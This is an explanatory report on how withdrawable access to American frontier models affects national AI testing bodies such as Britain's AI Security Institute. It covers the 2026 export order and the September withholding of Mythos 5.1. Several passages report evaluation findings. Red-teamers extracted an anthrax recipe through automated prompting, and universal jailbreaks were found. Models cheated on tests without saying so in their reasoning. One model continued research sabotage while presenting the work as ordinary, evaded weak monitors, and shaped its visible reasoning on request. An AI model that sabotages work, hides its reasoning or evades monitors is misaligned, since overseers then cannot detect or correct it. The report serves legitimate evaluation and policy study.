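# How withdrawable access to foreign frontier models affects national AI safety testing

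## What national AI testing bodies do, and who can cut off their access

National AI testing bodies are government organisations that evaluate AI models, mainly for risks to national security and public safety. Britain founded the best known, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023, and other countries have since set up similar ones. These bodies mainly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so a testing body in London, Paris or Tokyo mostly tests models that a foreign company owns and usually runs on computers outside the control of the testing body's government.

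The host state is the state whose law governs the developer, in practice the United States or China. A middle power is a state with the means to test AI models seriously but with no leading frontier developer of its own. Which states qualify is a matter of judgement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) decides using published estimates of the computing power used in training. It treats France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere build general-purpose models there, though below the frontier. Britain is also hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is American.

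### Evaluation, red-teaming and monitoring

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One of AISI's evaluations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Star. Because the task stays the same, testers can give it to each new model and compare the results.

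Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find weaknesses. The same report describes how four AISI specialists asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault. Red-teaming also measures how long the safeguards hold. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The institute still found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

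Monitoring means continuing to observe how a model behaves and how people misuse it after release. For example, after an update, a testing body might ask a chatbot the same anthrax questions it asked last month, to check whether an earlier fix still works. An outside body can do this with an ordinary customer account. But the developer holds the records of what other users do with the model, and the testing body sees them only if the developer shares them.

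### Why a state wants its own results

Developers test their own models and publish some of the results, but they also profit from releasing the models. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created AISI, said in the New York Times report that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that nothing in the present voluntary arrangement guarantees action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's own. A government without its own results would not learn of such a difference.

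Relying on the host state's test results also has drawbacks. The US testing centre had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026, when Congress began asking why. A middle power that relied on those reports would have had no new ones. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the report, critics fear altered or muted findings, while others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

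Early access also matters because a model that finds flaws in software is most useful to whoever can test it and repair their own systems first. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and held it back from the public, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. AISI released its findings six days after the announcement.

Schwab and colleagues describe the analyst Anton Leicht's view that rules made outside the host state have little influence on frontier developers, and that middle powers can achieve more by governing how models are deployed. This is a stronger argument against regulating developers than against testing their models, because a government deciding whether a hospital or a power company may use a model still needs to know what the model does. More funding alone will not remove some of the limits on testing.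 AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, so they must judge a model largely from its behaviour.

### Closed and open-weight models

A model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells use of the model as a service. A tester sends each question over the internet to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the servers send back the model's answer. Each request needs a valid account, and whoever operates the servers can cancel the account or remove the model at any time. The tester would still have the earlier answers but no copy of the model to run.

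Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A testing body that has stored a copy can keep running it on its own machines, whatever the developer or the host state later decides. That copy does not guarantee access to the next version, which the developer may choose not to release.

Open-weight models also trail the frontier. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On cyber tasks, a testing body left with only open-weight models would therefore be working some months behind the most capable systems in use. These figures don't cover other risks, and open-weight models don't help with testing the safeguards of a particular closed product.

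### The testing bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government and has no regulatory powers. Its profile lists funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. The technical team had just over 30 people in spring 2024, when AISI published its *Fourth progress report*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department until the summer of 2026, also gives a figure of more than 100 technical staff in its annual report and accounts (DSIT, 2026). It says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers.

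HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI an additional £120 million but does not state over how many years, so the sum cannot be added directly to the £66 million. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The package includes a new biosecurity laboratory that will use up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

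In July 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, left that full-time post at the end of September to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models, and only legislation could change this (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Ministers have relied on its reputation instead. In June 2026, a minister told Parliament that AISI has early access because developers respect it (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Foreign decisions cannot deprive Britain of its staff, its public computers or Inspect, the open-source evaluation software that AISI wrote and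 that several other national institutes now use.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the older name is still better known. It began under President Biden, when leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Its director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now acting director. Despite its smaller budget, CAISI has an advantage over AISI because it is based in the same country as the American developers.

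The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so its requests have legal force. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that none outside the EU legally required model developers to undergo evaluation, and that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on what it found.

Many of these organisations compare methods and run joint exercises through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network cannot order a developer to supply a model, and a member with access to a model cannot necessarily share that access with other members.

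### Where access can end

Access can end at five points. The table describes common commercial terms and how US law usually works. Its last two rows are based on practice in other fields, because the known interruptions to government testing happened in other ways.

| How access ends | Who decides | Usual notice | Whether a contract helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | The developer's management | None before a model's release; often weeks or months when the developer retires a released model | Yes: it can fix a period of supply and a period of notice |
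| Informal request from the host state | Host-state officials ask, and the developer decides whether to comply | None | A little: it gives the developer a reason to refuse or to ask for a time limit |
| Export control order | The host state's export authority; in the US, the Commerce Department | Often none, since an order can bind on receipt | Not against the order; it can still settle who keeps data and results |
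| Sanctions | The host state's government, in the US usually the Treasury; sometimes the testing body's own government | Often none, though authorities sometimes allow weeks to wind down | No: only a licence or exemption from the authority helps |
| Cloud provider's suspension | The company whose computers run the model | None for urgent security or legal reasons; often about a month for commercial ones | Yes for commercial disputes; no where the law requires the suspension |

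Relying on developers to grant access was a weakness from the start. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies agreed to let governments test models before release. By the following spring, according to Computer Weekly, MPs were worried about reports that AISI had been unable to get access to some of those models. The later access agreements may have helped, but the Commons committee concluded in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release.

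It can be hard to tell from outside whether a developer has withheld a model by its own choice or at its government's request, which matters to a testing body because it determines whom to negotiate with. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September 2026 interruption as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributed the interruption to the White House wanting American review first, "because they're American companies".

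An informal request gives a testing body little to contest, because there may be no published order or end date. The stated purpose in September was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reported that the White House reversed its position in October. A contract with the developer would not have bound the White House. It might have put the developer in a stronger position to resist the request, but a company that needs its government's goodwill has good reason to comply anyway.

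An export control order makes it an offence for the developer to supply the model, so the developer cannot choose to continue a testing body's access. Commercial contracts normally excuse a supplier from doing what the law forbids, so the testing body could not expect compensation. The US government used its export control powers over frontier models in June 2026.

Sanctions prohibit dealings with a named person, company or state. They are unlikely to target a friendly country's testing body. They are more likely to target a Chinese developer, and could be imposed by Washington or by the middle power's own government. Sanctions from either government could end the testing body's paid access to the developer's models and its technical support. Stored copies of open-weight models would still run, but the testing body would need legal advice on whether it could keep using them.

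A cloud provider can also stop work on open-weight models by suspending service, a risk that is easy to overlook. A testing body that downloads the weights but runs them on rented American servers no longer depends on the developer, but it does depend on the cloud company. Public computers of the kind AISI can use remove that dependence for open-weight models, but not for closed models, whose weights stay with the developer or its cloud partner.

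Anyone responsible for a testing programme therefore has to decide in advance which tests must continue through an interruption, for how long, and at what price. The September interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. That is short for a research project, but nearly three times as long as AISI took to release its findings on Mythos. A year-long interruption would need different preparations, because by the end of it the testing body would not have examined most of the models in use. On a budget of £66 million a year, AISI would keep spending £5.5 million a month even without a current frontier model to test. Some of that money pays for work that doesn't need such a model, and how much depends on which tests stop.

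## Listing which tests stop when access is lost

An access inventory lists the tests a testing body runs, the access each one needs and who can end that access. It should start from tests that staff have already run, because those records show what access the testers used rather than what a developer promised in an agreement. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers a workable set of headings: cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, loss of control, safeguards, and effects on society. Under each heading, staff should record the test, the exact model version, what access they had and for how many days, and the decision the result informed.

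It is easy to leave the number of days of access out of the list. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as one of three parts of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. Some testers get more than 20 working days before a release and some get none. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they could not run any test that takes three weeks, even though nobody had withdrawn their access.

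Charnock and colleagues sort model access into black-box (the tester sends questions and reads answers), grey-box (the tester also sees some of the model's internal workings) and white-box (the tester sees all of them). A list of which tests stop when access is lost needs finer categories, because a developer can remove one kind of access and leave the others in place.

### What each kind of access adds

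An ordinary customer account shows how the released product treats the public, including which harmful requests it refuses, but it is a poor guide to what the underlying model can do. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has filters on cyber and biology work, while Mythos 5, for vetted partners, has the relevant filters lifted. When Fable 5's filters detect a cyber request, most interfaces pass it to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A tester with a public account would have measured something close to the lower figure.

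Higher usage limits let a tester repeat each task and give the model longer to work on it. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the limits on ordinary accounts can prevent testers from getting statistically significant results. AISI found in 2026 that raising the compute cap changes measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that AI agents can solve, and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A testing body on ordinary limits would probably report models as weaker than they are.

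Safeguards-off access lets testers measure what a model can do when nothing blocks the request. The term covers two arrangements, and the inventory should record which one applies. In the first, the developer switches off the filters that surround the model. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI's July 2026 cyber tests were run this way. In the second, the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for its expert red-teaming in biology. Even that version considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small share of tasks, so a low score still needs checking.

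Visible reasoning, also called the chain of thought, is the text that many models write while working towards an answer. It helps testers tell whether a model cannot do a task or is declining to do it, and it can contain plans that the final answer leaves out. Some services show customers only a summary, and even the full text has gaps. The AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating in tests tried to cheat, often without any mention of it in the reasoning. Testers therefore also need a complete record of what the model did.

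A training snapshot is a copy of a model saved by the developer at one point in its development. Testers can compare several snapshots to see when an ability appeared and whether later training changed it. About a month after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, which it announced in April, AISI tested a newer snapshot. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this snapshot completed a test on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed the test before. AISI's launch-month result for Mythos Preview was already out of date.

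Permission to fine-tune a model lets a tester train it further on chosen examples to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards or restore a suppressed ability. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight protein models was effective, but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Testers can check whether a closed model's protections survive fine-tuning only if the developer allows it.

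A tester with the full weights can examine the model's internal calculations, which can reveal things that the model does not write down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested when its written reasoning did not mention this. A developer can allow some of this inspection through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. The results may be just as good, but the developer can end this access, whereas testers could keep running a model whose weights were held on national computers.

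Developers can supplement any of these kinds of access with documents and help from their staff. Details of training data, internal test results and safeguards help testers find blind spots and check the developer's claims. Some work is impossible without the developer's staff, such as AISI's red-teaming of the monitors that companies run on their own internal AI systems. Published documents alone support a narrower review. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the document with earlier ones from Anthropic and with those of OpenAI and Google. The Norwegian centre assessed transparency and whether outsiders could verify the claims, but did not test the models.

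### Which access developers have most reason to refuse

Developers hold back access partly because their models could be leaked or stolen. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates these dangers in an access-risk matrix. The study was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Experts reviewed drafts in early 2026.

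The matrix sets kinds of access against seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the authorised period.

It also rates weaponisation, meaning use of the model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. A high rating means the access is a primary route for the threat and an attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps meaningfully, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The study's text counts seven kinds of access, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.

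| Kind of access | Risks rated high | Example of the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Bypassing safeguards | A user learns from patterns in the refusals |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft; accidental exposure | Someone copies the weights, or leaves them in badly configured storage |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation; bypassing safeguards; weaponisation; continuing access | Someone removes safety controls or plants a hidden trigger |
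| Configuration | None | Hidden system instructions leak |
| Training data | Reconstruction; accidental exposure | Training methods serve as a blueprint |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Sensitive findings leak |
| Connected tools and software | Continuing access | A compromised tool lets an attacker return |
| Computers that run the model | Stolen credentials; continuing access | The developer struggles to detect or revoke the access |

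Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk. Changing a model's internals carries the most, while asking it questions and seeing evaluation results carry the least overall. Stolen credentials and continuing access make the other threats worse at every level, so the researchers recommend credentials that expire automatically. They also list data destruction requirements among possible contract terms. A testing body that accepts both measures could finish a project with neither the model nor its transcripts, so the inventory should record which files the body may keep.

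The study describes its ratings as indicative. It covers access for private evaluators and independent researchers but not for government regulators, and it does not examine what each test needs. For a government testing body, the matrix is therefore most useful for predicting which requests a developer will resist. Permission to retrain is likely to be among the hardest to obtain. The study places fine-tuning at the grey-box level, whereas Charnock and colleagues list it under white-box access, so it is safer for an agreement to name the function than to promise only "grey-box access", which might not include it.

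### Two AISI evaluations and the access they used

AISI's research-sabotage evaluation tests whether a model would undermine safety research inside the company that developed it. Companies increasingly use AI models to help with this research, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that a model that quietly damaged it could make later models more dangerous. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes the version AISI published in April 2026, which has 297 scenarios. In each one, the model acts as a research agent at a frontier company and completes a whole task without human help. The scenarios vary the purpose and method of the research, and whether the work threatens the tested model's own continued operation. Another AI model graded the transcripts, and people reviewed them.

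AISI tested pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. None of them sabotaged research unprompted. In a second test, AISI gave each model a work history in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output contradicted its reasoning in 65% of cases, presenting sabotaged work as ordinary work. The figure for the two earlier models was 5–8%.

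AISI could not have calculated those percentages without the full reasoning. It also needed early snapshots, since a company may use a model internally before selling it. In a previous round, the institute based some scenarios on its interactions with an early snapshot of Opus 4.5. An important weakness of the results is that every model could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, so a clean result may partly reflect a model that recognised the test.

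In June 2026 AISI repeated the evaluation on a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5, and Anthropic published the findings. This time AISI also used a non-public interface that supplied the probabilities the model gave to certain words in its output. AISI's new methods for making the scenarios more realistic relied on these probabilities. Mythos 5 continued sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview. The April figure for Mythos Preview was 7%, but AISI had since changed its methods and switched to the release version, and the published results do not separate the two effects. An inventory that recorded only the model's name would leave out the model version and the interface that each test used.

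A second June evaluation measured how easily people could monitor Mythos 5. AISI again had a pre-release snapshot and the model's full reasoning. In the first part, Mythos 5 had to complete an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one while another AI model monitored it for misconduct. Against a weak monitor that saw only its actions, Mythos 5 completed the harmful task more than 60% of the time. The monitor's detection score was below 60%, on a scale where guessing would score 50%. A stronger monitor did much better but still missed some cases.

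The second part tested whether models could control what appears in their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. Mythos 5 followed such instructions 64% of the time, Mythos Preview 78% and Opus 4.8 30%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something from a person reading it. AISI tried a third test, using impossible tasks to tempt the model into cheating, but could not draw confident conclusions because it had too little time and was concerned that the model recognised the test.

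AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that it was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but found in its own tests that it was as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview or slightly easier. Anthropic thought different tasks and monitoring arrangements most likely explained the disagreement.

### A worked example

The table covers eight tests by a testing body with the access that AISI had in June 2026. It considers three losses:

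- **Pre-release access lost.** The body waits for the release and then uses the public product, with its filters on.
- **Safeguards-off access lost.** The body still receives the model early and can read its reasoning, but the filters stay on.
- **All access lost.** The body cannot use any of the developer's models, even as a paying customer.

"Degraded" means the result comes later or is less certain. "Stopped" means the body can no longer get a valid result for that model. The entries are judgements based on Fable 5's filters and could differ for another developer's product.

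| Test | Access for a full result | Pre-release access lost | Safeguards-off access lost | All access lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range (attack on a simulated network) | Early snapshot, filters off, high usage limits | Stopped: a weaker model answers | Stopped: a weaker model answers | Stopped |
| Biology and chemistry questions | Helpful-only version | Degraded: late, and filters block some questions | Degraded: filters block some questions | Stopped |
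| Safeguard red-teaming | Final safeguards, before launch | Degraded: the public already has the product | Continues | Stopped |
| Autonomous software tasks | Early snapshot, high usage limits | Degraded: late, with lower limits | Continues | Stopped |
| Research-sabotage propensity | Early snapshot, full reasoning, word probabilities | Degraded: late, and based mainly on outputs | Degraded: filters may divert some AI research tasks | Stopped |
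| Reasoning monitorability | Early snapshot, full reasoning | Stopped if customers see only a summary | Degraded: filters may block harmful side tasks | Stopped |
| Language-specific harms | Public product | Continues | Continues | Stopped |
| Effects on users | Public product, volunteers | Continues | Continues | Degraded: surveys continue, experiments stop |

The first loss can turn into the third. Anthropic did not put Mythos 5 on general sale, so a testing body without special access could not have bought an unfiltered version later.

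Language-specific tests can largely continue when access is lost, because the harm arises in the product that people use. A middle power may also have to run these tests itself. Anthropic tested single harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. A government whose citizens mainly speak Dutch or Swahili would learn little from those results about its own language, but it could test that language with a customer account.

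If a developer closed AISI's accounts, the institute would keep its engineers, software and simulated networks but could not use them to test a model it can no longer run. Counting staff and tools as testing capacity when the model is missing is a common error. Managers can check for it by asking which frontier model each test last ran on, and when.

A test after release is not equivalent to one before it, because the company has already made its decision and users are already exposed to any fault. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing in September 2026. In its own assessment, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had tested Mythos 5 but could not check the improvement before release.

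Testing after release is still worthwhile, especially for safeguards. Within hours of getting Fable 5's launch safeguards, AISI found a way to obtain answers to single harmful cyber questions. After about two more days, the method also worked on some multi-step tasks, but not reliably on long ones. The testing was still under way when the product went on sale. The inventory should list pre-release and post-release safeguard tests separately, because losing pre-release access stops only the pre-release tests.

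Staff can replace many of the judgements in such a table with measurements, but only while they still have full access. They can run the same test with the filters on and off, with and without the reasoning, and at ordinary and high usage limits, then record how much the result changes. For the Firefox test, the fall from 88.4% to 8.8% is a fair estimate of what a tester would lose with the filters on.

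## How access was withdrawn and restored in 2026

Foreign access to American frontier models failed in two ways in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department issued an export order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide. In September the press revealed that the White House had asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. The EU's cybersecurity agency also waited three months to start testing one of the two Anthropic models, though no export control applied to the model for most of that time.

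### The June export order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show frontier models to the US government for up to 30 days before release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. From then on, it needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The restriction covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including some Anthropic employees. It also covered organisations based outside the United States, with no exception for allied governments or their testing bodies.

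Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Its other models stayed available, so a testing body with a customer account could still work on Opus 4.8.

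The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code.

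The government took the weakness more seriously. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, according to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. If so, Anthropic had some warning, unlike its customers.

AISI's work may have added to the concern. On the day of the launch, its red-team lead, Xander Davies, posted that the institute had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether this had influenced the order, and that the Wall Street Journal had pointed to the Amazon report instead. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control agency, later told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. A testing body that publishes a serious weakness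 should still expect the host state to read about it and possibly respond in a way that ends the testing.

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to a source quoted in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report published by the South China Morning Post. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that all of these organisations were American.

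On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days offline, which is the time from the letter to the end of the controls. Users outside the United States waited 19 days for Fable 5. Mythos 5 has no clear restoration date because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for international partners when the controls ended.

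Anthropic made concessions to end the order. It trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the company's commitments in Lutnick's letter: to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised designated US government partners wider early access to new models and their safeguards, along with its own staff and computing power to support testing. It made no equivalent promise to foreign testing bodies.

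### The "is-informed" letter and the dispute over remote use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it a notice known as an "is-informed" letter. The letter is private and takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need.

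BIS had used such letters for years, mainly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025. The June order was broader than earlier letters. It covered every foreign national, whereas earlier letters usually concerned particular counterparties, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains.

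The procedure makes access easier to remove than to restore. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress that BIS can issue an is-informed letter without approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. Anthropic could in principle have applied for a licence to supply AISI, but the application would have gone through a longer process than the order that imposed the licence requirement.

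The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations allow BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the concern about those users had a factual basis, but they know of no precedent for using the second provision to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

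Lawyers also dispute whether using a model remotely counts as an export at all. Customers of Fable 5 receive only its answers, never the weights. The arguments against calling this an export are as follows:

- **Past rulings.** BIS advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, provided the supplier did not transfer technology or source code. The opinions were still on the agency's website in June 2026.
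- **The meaning of "release".** Letting a foreigner inside the United States have controlled technology counts as an export only if the supplier releases that technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
- **The treatment of ordinary software.** The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, and BIS excludes it anyway.
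- **Pending legislation.** In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Its supporters would hardly need the bill if BIS already had that power.

The government has two possible replies. It could argue that remote use gives away the technology indirectly, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this practice, called distillation. The government could instead treat some of the answers as controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using certain items, and Rozenshtein thinks that could arguably cover instructions for a cyberattack. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter restricted the models and did not identify any such answers.

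Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but the essay calls the government's probable reading of "release" a considerable stretch. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in a Washington court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later.

The weakness of the legal case gives a testing body little protection. Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening even though it thought the order was wrong, and a developer that defied such an order would risk penalties long before a court ruled on it. The dispute also concerns only remote use. Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to model weights, so the government would have a stronger case for blocking a transfer of weights to another country than for switching off an account.

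### What testing the June order interrupted

It is not publicly known whether AISI kept its access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July. It probably lost access, because the order covered foreign organisations, the 26 June exemptions went to American ones, and Chatham House counts foreign safety institutes among those affected by the restrictions. But the Commerce Department deals with companies through private letters, so it could have approved an exception without announcing it.

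If AISI lost access to Mythos 5, it had regained it by late July. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* dates AISI's cyber tests of seven models to 25–28 July, and AISI (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was one of them. Any loss of access therefore lasted at most 43 days.

The order came after AISI had finished its most important work, the sabotage and monitoring evaluations of a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5. Anthropic published the findings. If the letter had arrived three weeks earlier, there might have been no British results to publish.

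Safeguard testing was more exposed to the withdrawal. AISI had not finished testing Fable 5's safeguards when the product went on sale on 9 June, and unless it kept special access, it had to stop on 12 June. Anthropic then changed the safeguards before the relaunch. CAISI, the American testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards, but there is no public record of AISI doing the same before the relaunch. AISI's results from early June were therefore for a version that no longer existed, and it would have had to repeat the tests to find out whether the new filter stopped its method.

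A testing body with only a customer account lost all access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Switching to OpenAI, the other leading American developer, would not have fully solved the problem, because on 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. Two suppliers under the same government can become unavailable in the same month for related reasons.

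*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that ordinary continuity plans had not covered this kind of event. Such plans usually cover a supplier's failure, after which the customer can demand a repair or claim on the contract. In June the supplier was working normally and wanted to continue the service, but the law prevented it.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's system card, and only vetted users can use Mythos 5.1 directly. On 9 September the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing before the release, although comparable American organisations had. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper described this as the first time a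 developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. MPs were already worried about reports of missing access in 2024, so the claim may depend on what counts as a major model.

Because Fable 5.1 was on general sale, AISI could still test it as a customer, but only after release and with the filters on.

Anthropic gave no public explanation at first. A possible one emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Politico presented the handling of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying with the request. Anthropic's launch announcement had said only that the company was working with the US government to extend access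 to more partners.

The date of the request is not public. If the request was why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, officials must have made it before 1 September, more than three weeks before the press found out. Alternatively, Anthropic might have held the model back on its own initiative, expecting officials to object after what happened in June.

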